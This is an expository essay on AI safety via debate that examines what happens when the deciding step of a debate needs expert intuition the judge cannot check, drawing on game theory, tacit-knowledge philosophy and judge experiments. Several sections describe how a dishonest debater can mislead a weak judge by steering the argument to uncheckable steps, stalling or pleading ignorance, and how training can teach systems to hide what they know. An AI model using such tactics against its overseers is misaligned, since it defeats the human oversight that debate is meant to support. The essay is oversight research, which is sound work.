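# AI debates that turn on expert intuition or taste the judge cannot check

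## How a debate narrows to one claim, and what the judge must be able to do with it

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems on questions their overseers cannot answer unaided. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a judge, either a person or a weaker model, picks the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei introduced it in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to train systems more capable than their trainers. The usual alternative, having people rate a system's answers directly, stops working once the raters cannot tell a good answer from a bad one.

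Debate is meant to break a large disagreement into smaller ones until the judge can settle what is left. Some expert disagreements do not seem to break down that far. An experienced researcher may look at a promising result and correctly sense that it will not hold up, but be able to say little about why. If the right answer depends on an intuition that the judge does not share, it is not obvious how a debate can help.

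### One path through the tree

Two debaters see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making brief statements, up to a limit, and the judge reads the exchange and names a winner. The game is zero-sum, and truth affects the debaters' reward only through the judge's verdict. Irving and colleagues rest the scheme on one claim, that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie, and they call this claim empirical. If it holds, honesty is the winning strategy, and a system trained by debating can afterwards give its answer without a debate.

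In their example, Alice and Bob debate where a traveller should go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when the debater whose turn it is sees nothing more to say that would change the judge's mind. The judge's confidence is not a reason to stop, because the judge may have felt sure of Bali before hearing about the passport, and then sure of Alaska before hearing about the expedited service.

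The debaters could have argued about beaches or February temperatures instead. All the possible points and replies form a tree, and a full justification of the right answer would include the whole tree, which is far too large to show anyone. A debate follows a single path down it. If both debaters are strong, each chooses the points that best support its side, so the outcome of one path is evidence about the other paths. Similarly, a novice who could not assess a single move in the board game Go can watch two strong players finish a game and count the score.

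Counting primes shows the narrowing at its cleanest. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are up to some large number *x*, and also how many there are up to *x*/2. If her total is false, then her count for at least one of the two halves is false as well. Bob says which half. Alice splits that half again, Bob points again, and for numbers up to about a million some twenty halvings bring them to a single number. The judge has only had to add and subtract along the way, and now tests whether that one number is prime. (Bob must be able to find the false half each time. In what researchers call an obfuscated argument, a long case for a false answer, neither debater can locate the flaw.)

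Irving and colleagues generalise this with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of what resources a problem takes to solve. Write *H* for the judge's final check, a fast procedure that returns 1 for true and 0 for false. Alice wins on question *q* under best play if

∃*x*₀ ∀*x*₁ ∃*x*₂ … *H*(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂, …) = 1.

In words, she has an opening *x*₀ such that, whatever Bob replies (*x*₁), she has a further statement *x*₂, and so on down to a position that *H* accepts. Debates of this form can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Complexity theorists believe this class is far larger than the set of problems *H* could decide alone.

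By the theorem, each such problem has some fast judge for whom best play leads to the right answer. The theorist is free to choose that judge to fit the problem, but a laboratory has to work with the judges it can hire or build. The proof does not guarantee that a given person can carry out the check that a given question needs.

### What the judge has to supply

The verdict therefore depends on the end point, the last and smallest claim to which the debate narrows. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the announcement that accompanied the proposal, describes the debaters working through simpler and simpler factual disputes until they reach a claim "simple enough for direct judging". Sam Bowman sets a stricter standard in the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*. He hopes that every answer anyone relies on will lead back to a context in which the human "fully understood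 why that answer is correct".

The judge needs at least something to check. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) point out that if two debaters have seen a coin land and the judge has not, they cannot usefully debate whether it came up heads. But a debate can be useful even if the judge can check very little. In a game that OpenAI's researchers played informally, the debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog and the judge does not. Each debater may show the judge one pixel and cannot falsify it. Alice says that a small rectangle contains the cat's green eye. Bob, who is defending "dog", has to say it is a blade of grass. Alice answers that grass would also leave green at the top or bottom of the rectangle, and they narrow their disagreement to a single pixel whose colour the judge can see. The honest player usually won, but Irving and Askell were wary of this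 result because people find it hard to improvise detailed lies and an AI system might not.

Debates about real questions seldom narrow to something as easy to check as a pixel, and one doubt Irving and colleagues raise is whether the judge will understand the claim that remains. They imagine a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never met, where Alice claims that a particular lemma contains the first mistake. The debaters narrow the dispute to one inference about "free functors" and "left adjoints". A judge who knows neither term can still see that the disputed line follows from three lines that both sides accept, and Alice cannot now attack those three because she has already said where the first mistake is. Irving and colleagues expected this to make readers uneasy, and they asked whether people are good at checking the logic of sentences whose words they do not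 understand, and whether a debater could slip a hidden flaw past them.

In the lemma case, the judge at least has a mechanical procedure to follow. Irving and colleagues' more serious doubt was that sophisticated arguments use concepts the judge cannot understand, and that people routinely reason with such concepts in ways nobody knows how to formalise. Weighing several lines of evidence may itself rely on methods that a debater would first have to persuade the judge to trust, which might be impossible. They conceded that complexity theory may no longer be reassuring if AI systems must use "powerful but informal reasoning", or if humans cannot formalise their own criteria. They considered an honest admission of ignorance acceptable in such cases, but thought a successful lie could be disastrous.

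Judges can go wrong even on material they are able to understand. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each judge one debate about a detective story with a known culprit. When the researchers rewrote one side's speeches to use jargon, padding, fallacies or an early anchor, verdicts moved towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether or not it was right. They kept only rewrites that had swayed at least one AI judge, so the figure applies to selected tactics rather than to rhetoric in general. Detective stories need no special training to follow, so a better or more careful judge could have resisted these tactics. It is less clear how much care would help a judge who lacks the skill that the last step requires.

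### Knowing without being able to say

A tacit judgement rests on trained skill, and its holder cannot fully justify it in words. The term goes back to the philosopher Michael Polanyi. In *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, Polanyi (1966) observed that we can pick out a familiar face among a million but usually cannot tell how we do it. Medical students struggle for weeks before they can see the true shapes in a lung X-ray, and no teacher could have told them what they finally learn. Polanyi thought science worked this way throughout. He held that no rules account for how a scientist finds a good idea for starting an inquiry, and that intuition is "a work-a-day skill for scientific guessing" with only a chance of being right. Researchers now use the term "research taste" for skill at telling which problems, methods or experiments are worth pursuing before the results are in.

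Asking the expert to try harder to explain may not help. Polanyi cites an experiment in which the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary flashed nonsense syllables at people and followed certain syllables with an electric shock. The subjects soon anticipated the shock at the right syllables but could not identify them. A skilled person may also be wrong about how the skill works, as many cyclists are.

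Cycling also shows that when an expert cannot explain a skill, someone else may be able to. To stay upright, a rider who tips by an angle *α* at speed *v* must steer into a curve whose radius is proportional to *v*²/*α*. Polanyi's point was that this formula is useless to a learner, but a judge doesn't need to learn to ride. If a debate depended on whether a certain curve would keep a rider upright, a debater could give the formula and the judge could check the arithmetic.

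So it matters why a piece of knowledge is tacit. Collins (2010), in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, gives three reasons, which he restates in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a later reply to reviewers. Relational tacit knowledge goes unspoken because someone is keeping a secret or does not realise what the other person needs to hear, and people can state it a bit at a time. Much of what the builders of an early type of laser learned from one another was of this kind. Somatic tacit knowledge lies in the body, as the ability to balance on a bicycle does, and scientists can in principle spell it out. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community and its practices. Riding in traffic requires some of it, as does a master baker's sense of how far a loaf may depart from the ideal and still be acceptable. Collins sees no way to make collective tacit knowledge explicit "as far as we can foresee",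 but allows that some future genius might find one.

The difference affects what a debater can do. It can state what experts have neglected to say, and it might replace trained perception with a measurement, if it can find one. A community's sense of what counts as a serious warning is harder to put into words or measure. Collins stresses that the three kinds of knowledge usually occur together and feel alike to the person who has them, so an expert's "I just don't trust it" isn't enough to tell which kind is involved.

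*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much of a field's shared judgement its stated criteria fail to capture. It compares a model trained directly on texts and people's verdicts on them with a model trained on scores for criteria that a program could check or a language model could apply from a written description. In academic peer review, the second model recovered about 61% of the signal that the first found for predicting which papers reviewers accept. The paper rules out several mundane explanations for the remainder but does not call it tacit knowledge. Its figures also concern what reviewers prefer, which may differ from what is true.

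### Which end points cause trouble

A debate can depend on tacit judgement and still work. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes crisp tasks, where success is verifiable and experts reliably agree, from fuzzy tasks, which lack clear criteria and on which reasonable experts may differ. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. People can tell whether an image shows a bus, for example, though hardly anyone could write down the criteria. Others are hard to supervise because human judgement about them is systematically flawed. The paper's example is the luminiferous aether. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed, without good evidence, that this medium carried light.

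A debate can end at a step the judge can check alone, by logic, calculation, a quotation or a record. It can also end at a tacit judgement that the judge is able to make, like seeing the bus. The judge cannot explain that verdict, but it is sound and the debate has succeeded. The third possibility is a tacit judgement that only experts can make, and this is the only case in which the judge is not equipped to answer the question that remains.

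The boundaries are not always clear, even in mathematics. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), which uses debate in training, tells its judge to accept standard undergraduate results without proof, and to mark a solution wrong if it cites an advanced result without proving it. The judge decides which results count as standard. It will mostly decide correctly if it has a mathematical education, and otherwise it can only guess.

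Debate and related methods assume that a single human can judge every subtask clearly and correctly. Bowkis and colleagues doubt this for research questions, where some subtasks will remain matters of judgement on which experts disagree. They add that breaking a question down is still worthwhile if each piece is easier to judge than the whole. That seems right, but a debate follows only one path through the pieces. If that path ends at the single hard piece, the judge can't reach a verdict just because the other pieces are easy.

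### The kink in the curve

An invented case makes this concrete. A lab has a new method for training language models, with excellent results in small trials, and must decide whether to keep it for a full-sized model. Alice argues for "keep" and Bob for "drop". The judge can read a training log but has never trained a large model, and before the debate gives "keep" a 75% chance of being right. The true answer is "drop". Bob's argument has four steps:

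1. The gain appears in three runs.
2. All three runs share one data set.
3. The loss curve of each run, which plots the model's error as training proceeds, has the same kink.
4. A kink like that means the gain will vanish at scale.

The judge can check the first three steps in the logs. If Alice denies any of them, Bob points to the entry and wins, so a capable Alice concedes them all. She says that loss curves often have kinks and that this one is harmless. Bob is right that the kink is harmful, but his claim rests on experimental intuition, which researchers acquire over years of watching runs succeed and fail, and he has no log entry to point to.

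The dispute is realistic. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) compares eleven optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a model's weights during training. The best alternatives to AdamW, the standard choice, gave only modest speedups, which shrank as models grew, to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters. Yet *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) reports that three such alternatives kept their advantage in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters if experimenters correctly rescaled settings such as the learning rate. With a less suitable rescaling rule, the speedup of one of them, Muon, fell below 1.1 times at the largest size. Specialists could therefore reasonably disagree about whether a small-scale gain will last in larger models, depending on how they interpret details that an outsider would overlook.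 The judge in the invented case has been shown the relevant detail but cannot tell what it means.

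## Why a step the judge cannot check goes to the more plausible answer

In the debate about the training method, the judge's initial 75% for "keep" amounts to odds of 3 to 1. By Bayes' rule, the judge should multiply those odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if one answer is true than if the other is. Suppose the facts from Bob's first three steps are, taken together, twice as probable if the right answer is "drop". The odds for "keep" become

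3 × ½ = 1.5,

that is, 1.5 to 1, or 60%. Bob has now proved everything he can prove, and the judge still leans towards Alice. To change the verdict, the fourth step must supply a likelihood ratio of more than 1.5 in favour of "drop".

Someone with the right experience might get a likelihood ratio of 10 from the look of the kink, which would leave "keep" at 13%. The judge has only Bob's word that the kink is harmful. Bob would say so whether or not it were true, because he wins only if the judge believes him. His statement therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1 and leaves the odds unchanged. The same goes for Alice's reply that the kink is harmless.

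Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, build a formal model of debate on this arithmetic. When the pieces of evidence are independent, they add the logarithms of the ratios instead of multiplying the ratios. Each debater presents its strongest evidence first, and the judge's final error depends on the evidence each side has not yet presented when the debate ends. More turns reduce the error, and it disappears once a debate is long enough for one debater to present everything relevant. But the judge in their model can verify any single fact about the world. Bob's judge cannot verify his reading of the kink, so that evidence goes uncounted however long the debate lasts.

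### The same game in both worlds

If both debaters play as well as possible, then under a fairly simple condition the judge can learn nothing about who is right from how they argue, whatever rule the judge uses to decide. The debater who is right will not answer questions more readily or give fuller reasons in a way that helps the judge.

The logs would look the same to the judge in two possible worlds. In world K the kink is harmless, so "keep" is right, and in world D it is harmful, so "drop" is right. Given everything the judge has checked, K has probability *p*, here 0.6. The argument applies to any fixed rule for turning a transcript into a verdict, including one that sometimes tosses a coin. It assumes that the debaters can make the same statements in both worlds, and that each cares only about winning.

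1. The possible statements, the judge's rule and the rewards are the same in K and D, so the debaters play the same zero-sum game in both.
2. Such a game has a single value. Under optimal play Alice wins with some probability *v*, and *v* is the same in K and D.
3. The judge is right if Alice wins in K or Bob wins in D, so the judge's accuracy is *pv* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *v*).
4. That is a weighted average of *p* and 1 − *p*, so it cannot exceed the larger of the two.

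With *p* = 0.6, the accuracy is 0.4 + 0.2*v*. It peaks at 60% when *v* = 1, meaning Alice always wins. The judge could have done equally well by choosing "keep" after the third step, without hearing the rest of the debate. A judge who wants to be right as often as possible will therefore side with the more plausible answer, and will be wrong whenever the correct answer is "drop".

The transcripts in the two worlds may differ. A debater with several equally good moves might habitually choose one in K and another in D, and an attentive judge could notice the habit. But if the judge acts on it, the judge's decision rule changes, which creates a new game to which the proof also applies. The proof holds for debates of any length, including those in which the judge asks questions.

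Irving and colleagues worried about a related failure, belief bias, people's tendency to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. They suggested taking a majority vote among several judges, giving more weight to the better ones, or wording the instructions differently. These measures could help judges who can follow an argument but resist it. They would not help when the judge has reasoned correctly from the available evidence but cannot check the deciding step. A panel of judges who cannot read loss curves would still be applying a fixed rule.

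The effect on training is worse than a single wrong verdict. In the original proposal, the debaters choose which answers to defend, and both may choose the same one. If "drop" loses whenever a case looks like this one, both debaters learn to say "keep". They learn this for harmful kinks too, even if they can recognise them. The trained system would then answer "keep", and nobody at the lab would know that the answer was open to dispute.

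### Costless talk and partial proof

Economists reached similar results well before anyone proposed AI debate. They use "cheap talk" for statements that cost nothing to make and that the listener cannot verify. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows a number and a receiver who acts on the sender's report. When the two want somewhat different things, the sender reveals only a range that contains the number. The receiver learns more when the two sides' preferences are more alike.

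Each debater wants the same verdict whatever the truth is, so its preferences do not resemble the judge's. Kamada and Siththaranjan (2024), in *When Can Communication Be Informative?*, prove that when a receiver has only two possible actions, a single sender's cheap talk can be informative only if sender and receiver agree on one action in some state of the world and on the other action in some other state. For example, a seller who always wants the customer to buy will send whichever message makes a purchase most likely, so the message conveys nothing about the product. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025) models two parties who exchange messages before deciding whether to cooperate, and proves that if every type of sender wants the other side to cooperate, no finite number of extra rounds of cheap talk makes the messages informative.

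Kamada and Siththaranjan found that the result for two actions does not always hold with three or more, where even parties with perfectly opposed preferences can sometimes communicate. If there are only two states of the world, though, this communication never helps the receiver and may harm them.

All this concerns one informed party. Debate adds a second with the opposite interest, which makes a great difference once somebody can prove something. In *Partial Provability in Communication Games*, Lipman and Seppi (1992) studied parties who care about the decision rather than the facts, as in trials, lobbying and political debates. They found that the truth can come out even if the parties can prove very little. In *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability*, Lipman and Seppi (1995) explain that conflict helps because whenever the listener draws a mistaken conclusion,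 one of the speakers has a reason to correct it. Irving and colleagues hope for much the same from debate. Bob has every reason to correct the judge about the kink, but he has no evidence that the judge can check.

Glazer and Rubinstein (2001), in *Debates and Decisions*, give an example in which a question has five aspects, each supporting one of two debaters. The listener wants to side with whoever has at least three. Only the debaters know which aspects support whom. They may raise only aspects that support their own side, and there is time for two arguments in total. The 32 possible combinations are equally weighted, so a listener who hears nothing gets 16 of them wrong. If one debater speaks first and the other replies, the best judging rule gets only 3 wrong. Letting one debater make both arguments leads to at least 4 mistakes, and having them speak simultaneously leads to at least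 5.

The debaters in this example want the same thing in every combination, but the arguments they can make depend on the truth, so each combination is a different game. If they could claim any aspect they liked, all 32 combinations would be the same game. One debater would win with the same probability *v* in every combination, and the listener would make 16(1 − *v*) + 16*v* = 16 mistakes on average, as many as with no debate.

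Glazer and Rubinstein also describe a variant in which the judge makes no mistakes. One debater names three aspects as favourable without proving any of them, and the other wins only by showing that one of the three is not. An unproved claim is informative here because the opponent could expose it if it were false. In the kink case, Alice's claim that the kink is harmless is also unproved, but Bob could not expose it if it were false.

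A judge who reasons well about such games may become harder on Bob, because a listener can learn from what a debater leaves out. In one of Glazer and Rubinstein's survey questions, your opponent has cited an expert's report that one television channel was better on Tuesday. You have equally good reports favouring the other channel on Wednesday and Thursday, but time to cite only one. About 69% of 58 students thought Wednesday was the better reply. Citing Thursday instead would suggest that Wednesday's report favoured your opponent.

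Now suppose that half of all harmful kinks leave some further mark in the logs and that harmless kinks never do. When Bob points to no such mark, his silence is twice as probable if the kink is harmless. The odds for "keep" double from 1.5 to 3, which returns the judge to 75%, the same confidence as before Bob's first three steps. The inference is sound. Over many such cases it raises the judge's accuracy from 60% to 80%, because the marks now identify half of the harmful kinks. In the remaining 20% of cases, the expert is right but has no mark to point to, and the judge gets all of them wrong.

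### When the two games differ

The proof fails if the truth affects what the debaters can do or what they gain, as when only the honest side can produce certain evidence. Bob might propose a medium-sized run in which the gain would disappear if the kink is harmful and remain otherwise. Ravindran and Cui (2020), in *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games*, study rivals who can supply experiments rather than just assertions. They found that for most zero-sum preferences, the truth is fully revealed in every equilibrium. With only two possible states, it is enough that a sender has any real stake in what the receiver believes. This is almost the reverse of the result for cheap talk. If a test like Bob's is practical, the disputed step can be checked by experiment, and the debate does not have to turn on intuition.

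A lie may also be harder to keep up than the truth. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) adds a penalty for misreporting to the model of one sender and one receiver. In practice, the penalty may come from audits, the work of falsifying records or a dislike of lying. When interests conflict sharply, the receiver learns nothing if there is no penalty, and the sender reports something close to the truth if the penalty is very high. Between those extremes, senders exaggerate and receivers discount what they hear.

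A debater who lies risks contradiction. The liar in the photograph game had to explain the pixels around the supposed blade of grass. Kovařík and Carey expect that holding debaters to their earlier statements will usually help the honest side, since a true account is consistent with itself. If Alice calls the kink harmless, Bob can ask what caused it and what else that cause would do to the curve, and a false answer may conflict with something in the logs. But this depends on how many checkable consequences the disputed judgement has, and "it looks wrong to me" has very few. A system that has practised both sides of thousands of such disputes might also find it quite easy to lie consistently.

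The judge may know more than the proof allows. Someone with a little feel for loss curves might be slightly readier to say "drop" when the kink is harmful, even without knowing why. Write *v*ᴷ and *v*ᴰ for Alice's chance of winning in each world. The judge's accuracy is now *pv*ᴷ + (1 − *p*)(1 − *v*ᴰ), which is greater than *p* only if

(1 − *v*ᴰ) / (1 − *v*ᴷ) > *p* / (1 − *p*) = 1.5.

The judge must be more than 1.5 times as likely to choose "drop" when the kink is harmful as when it is harmless. The fourth step needed the same ratio at the start. A judge below that ratio does better to choose "keep" every time.

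Finally, a lab could reward the debaters based on how the full-sized model turns out, so that a debater earns reward for defending "drop" only if "drop" is right.

### Other defaults

Siding with the likelier answer is one possible default for a step the judge cannot check. The designer of a debate may choose another.

The judge could call the debate undecided and treat it as a draw, but the proof still applies. Alice's chance of winning minus her chance of losing is now the same in both worlds, so the verdicts still do not favour the true answer over the false one. But the judge no longer has to guess. Choosing "keep" is right 60% of the time and wrong 40% of the time, so if a wrong verdict does more than 1.5 times as much harm as a right one does good, it is better to choose neither answer. In training, a draw neither rewards nor punishes a debater for reporting a correct intuition, so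 the system does not learn to suppress or to report what it knows about the kink.

In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed a more demanding rule, in which the judge rewards a debater for admitting ignorance only if the debater successfully argues that the ignorance is justified. If asked about the holiday, Alice might say that Bali and Alaska are too different to compare. To defeat her, Bob must find an advantage of Bali that the judge thinks no advantage of Alaska offsets.

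They explain the rule with a game that may be too long to finish. Suppose a debate can last only 100 moves, and Alice says that this is too few to settle who wins the game. The debaters then play, with Bob trying to win within that limit and Alice trying to hold out. If Bob wins in time, he has refuted her. Otherwise, she has shown that the result depends on moves beyond the limit.

Applied to the training method, the rule would let a debater say that the answer depends on a kink this judge cannot interpret. The opponent could win by producing an argument that the judge can check in full. When no such argument exists, the rule seems to give a good outcome. Unlike counting moves, however, it requires judges to recognise that they cannot interpret the kink, and people who have read a few training logs may think they understand more than they do.

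Irving and colleagues also saw that debate becomes useless if the best strategy is to argue that nobody can know anything. They thought overseers would notice if debaters pleaded ignorance too often. Overseers might not notice the opposite failure, in which a debater should have admitted ignorance but the opponent couldn't show it. With research questions, excessive pleading of ignorance seems a real danger, because almost every empirical argument relies somewhere on a judgement about what is comparable or normal. If pleading ignorance reliably wins, debaters will learn to find that judgement and plead ignorance about it. The system's answer will then describe the judge's limits accurately but omit whatever the system could tell about the kink.

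Discouraging this by penalising both debaters when a debate is inconclusive would mean the game is no longer zero-sum. Kovařík and Carey point out that the debaters would then have a reason to cooperate, each ignoring the other's weak points so that the debate appears to reach a conclusion.

The other common default is a burden of proof, under which one side loses unless it makes its case. Formal work on debate often uses such a rule. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) restates a 2024 protocol in which one debater works through a long computation and a challenger may object at any step. If the challenger never objects, the first debater wins. If the challenger objects, the disputed step goes to a human-judgement oracle, a human who can answer small questions and whose answers the theory treats as correct. The verifier asks the oracle the same question many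 times and averages the replies. This removes random error, but it doesn't help when the judge lacks the skill to read a kink.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) adds a rule that the proposer of an answer loses if the answer depends too much on any small part of the supporting evidence. Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 papers support it, and the proposer says that two thirds do. If the claim is false, at least a sixth of the 99 papers must have been misreported, so a challenger who picks one of the papers said to support the claim at random has at least a 1 in 4 chance of finding a misreported one. If the proposer instead says that exactly 50 papers support the claim, a single error would overturn it, and the challenger would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it. Under the rule, the challenger can win just by objecting that the claim depends on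 every one of those papers.

Li and colleagues think it reasonable to distrust an argument that relies on fuzzy human judgements and would collapse if one of them were wrong. On their measure of sensitivity, the two-thirds majority scores 4, and so does a chain of four steps that must all hold, like Bob's argument. A strict limit on sensitivity would reject Bob's argument whether or not he is right about the kink. A looser limit would admit it, and the challenger would send the kink to the human, whose answer the protocol takes as correct. They note that all earlier theory on debate treats human judgement as an oracle of this kind, and they prove that no protocol that can only query the oracle can use substantially fewer queries than theirs. They conclude that further progress requires assuming something more about human judgement. For tacit judgements, we would first need to establish whether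 the human's answer is reliable.

In the kink case, assigning the burden of proof decides the verdict before the debate starts. If Bob must show that the kink is harmful, "keep" wins and the judge is right 60% of the time. If Alice must show that it is harmless, "drop" wins and the judge is right 40% of the time. The lower accuracy may be worth accepting if wrongly keeping the method would waste a very expensive training run, but the lab could decide which mistake is worse without a debate.

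What a designer treats as the status quo also matters. Spiegler, in *Pro Arguments, Con Arguments and Status Quo Bias*, models debates over several issues and finds that arguments against an option have more effect than arguments for one. Some arguments that count equally against the status quo and a comprehensive reform still decide the debate in favour of the status quo. A burden of proof on new methods would have a similar effect in a laboratory. Debaters who had to prove their proposals would learn not to propose anything that depends on an intuition, even a correct one. If critics had the burden instead, debaters could safely propose methods whose flaws only an expert could see.

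### Steering towards uncheckable steps

A default also affects debates that could have ended at a step the judge can check. If the judge applies the default whenever a debate reaches a step they cannot check, the debater it favours can win by steering the debate to such a step. The opponent has to find a line of argument in which every possible reply still leads to something the judge can check.

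Alice has already used this advantage by conceding Bob's first three steps and disputing only the fourth. Suppose Bob avoids the fourth step and cites an archived run, which the judge can confirm had the same kink and lost its gain at full size. Alice answers that the old run used a different learning-rate schedule, which makes it a poor guide to the new method. The judge can confirm that the schedules differ but can't tell whether the difference matters. Without contradicting the logs, Alice has returned the debate to a question only an expert could settle.

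Kovařík and Carey describe a related tactic, in which a dishonest debater raises an unlikely problem that has an equally unlikely solution. The judge's confidence in the true answer drops to zero, and the honest debater has to use a turn to show that the solution is in place. In more elaborate versions, the honest debater needs several turns to answer each one the liar takes. Eventually the judge runs out of patience and picks the answer that seems more plausible on the surface. An uncheckable step is more effective than this stalling, because extra turns do not help the honest debater answer it.

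If the judge treats an uncheckable step as undecided, the more plausible answer loses its advantage, but a losing debater can avoid defeat by steering the debate to such a step. A debater with a 10% chance of winning on steps the judge can check should do this as soon as it can if an undecided debate counts as half a win. Irving and colleagues noticed similar behaviour in Go, where a player who is behind will start a large fight because only winning counts. They suggested that the judge might award graded scores, which would penalise a risky move that makes the expected result worse. Graded scores would not deter a debater from steering towards a favourable default, because that improves its expected result.

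Two proposed warning signs would miss this problem. Irving and colleagues suggest checking whether each new statement still changes the judge's mind at the end of the debate. Kovařík and Carey suggest checking whether reversing the speaking order changes the outcome. In the kink case, the judge's confidence in "keep" settles at 60% after the third step, and the verdict is the same whoever speaks last.

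## What experiments with non-expert judges have tested

The proof about the kink assumes debaters who play as well as possible and care only about winning. People and current AI systems don't meet these assumptions, and a judge who can't check a claim might still notice that one side is struggling to defend it, so experiments are needed to find out how judges do in practice. These experiments require debaters who know more than the judge, and the easiest way to arrange this is to let the debaters read something the judge has not read.

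### A story the judge has not read

For *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues recruited 19 people, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, to debate and judge questions about science-fiction short stories. The two debaters could read the whole story and defended opposite answers. The judge saw only their arguments and the short passages they quoted, which software checked against the story.

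Judges picked the correct answer in 84% of debates, although the debaters had revealed only 3.5% of the text on average. Accuracy was 74% in consultancy, where the judge questions a single expert who argues for the correct answer half the time and for the wrong one otherwise. When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, the difference disappeared (78% for debate, 80% for consultancy). GPT-4 kept repeating quotations and was not good at defending wrong answers.

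Quotations from the story decided these debates. Michael and colleagues left out questions that a sentence or two of the story could settle, so judges still had to draw inferences, but they could base them on genuine quotations. The reasons judges got roughly two dozen debates wrong are more relevant to tacit judgement. In 29% of those debates, the dishonest debater had appealed to a false intuition the judge held. In 4%, the correct answer required large inferences or guesses beyond the text, but that is a single debate, too few to support a conclusion. The judges also rarely had a prior opinion to overcome. In 91% of debates they began between 45% and 55% confident in either answer, whereas the judge of the training method begins at 75%.

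*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used the same collection of stories, with language models as debaters and both people and weaker models as judges. Debate helped the judges here too, and more persuasive debaters made them more accurate. The judges again relied on verified quotations. Their task was quite different from those that *Empirical Progress on Debate* (Michael, 2024) gives as the reason for studying oversight, such as judging an AI system's long report on public policy or scientific experiments.

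### Problems the judge can see but not solve

In the kink case, the judge lacks an ability rather than a text. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared both kinds of gap across nine tasks, with 128 questions from each. When only the debaters could see an article, all but the weakest judge answered more accurately with debate than alone. Judges did better still when the researchers gave them the article, so debate had mainly been a way of getting evidence to them.

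Most of debate's benefit disappeared in mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge, where the judge and debaters saw the same material. GPT-3.5 judged somewhat better with a debate than without one, Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no significant gain, and the weakest judge, Gemma 7B, did worse. Cutting the debates from three rounds to one made no significant difference. Debate still beat consultancy, but Kenton and colleagues concede that this is a weak comparison because their consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. The decisive step was a calculation, a logical inference or a fact, depending on the task.

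Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when debate helps a judge who can see everything. They used 976 programming problems and the 120 abstract grid puzzles of the ARC-AGI-2 test. One copy of a stronger model proposed a solution, another copy could agree or disagree as its critic, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, the proposer defended its solution without a critic. The score, macro-F1, averages how well the judge recognises correct solutions and how well it recognises incorrect ones. The last two columns below show how often judges who reached a correct verdict had worked it out for themselves instead of repeating what a participant said.

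| Stronger model and judge | Task | Gain from debate (points) | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

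With a simpler prompt for the judge, the first gain shrank to 7.3 points. In the three pairs where debate helped, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge treated the critique as a claim to verify. For example, the critic might supply an input on which the program fails, and the judge would work through it. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critique as if it were testimony. The decisive step was a calculation or a counterexample. Almost all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and later rebuttals changed hardly any verdicts.

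Readers of *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a LessWrong forum post about this work, raised two objections. One was that macro-F1 can mislead. If half the solutions are correct, a judge who approves 90% of them at random scores about 0.40, while one who approves 50% at random scores 0.50. A judge could therefore gain nearly ten points just by approving fewer solutions, but would then also reject more correct ones. In the three successful pairs, wrong approvals fell by 7 to 10 points while wrong rejections stayed roughly level, so these judges did get better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones.

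The other objection was that a critic who may agree is not really an adversary, and the researchers accepted this. The distinction matters a great deal for tacit judgement. The judge learns something from hearing Bob call the kink harmful if he was free to call it harmless, but not if he was rewarded only for opposing Alice. In the successful pairs, judges who heard the critic scored within three points of the critic's own score, as would be expected if they were largely adopting the opinion of a critic with no assigned side.

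These five pairs also don't cover a case like the kink in the loss curve, where an expert at reading loss curves would know more than the judge and the judge could not run anything to check the expert's claim. Whenever the critic in these pairs knew more than the judge, the judge could check what the critic said. Elasky and colleagues say they hope debate will carry over to research ideas and experimental design, but they have not shown that it does.

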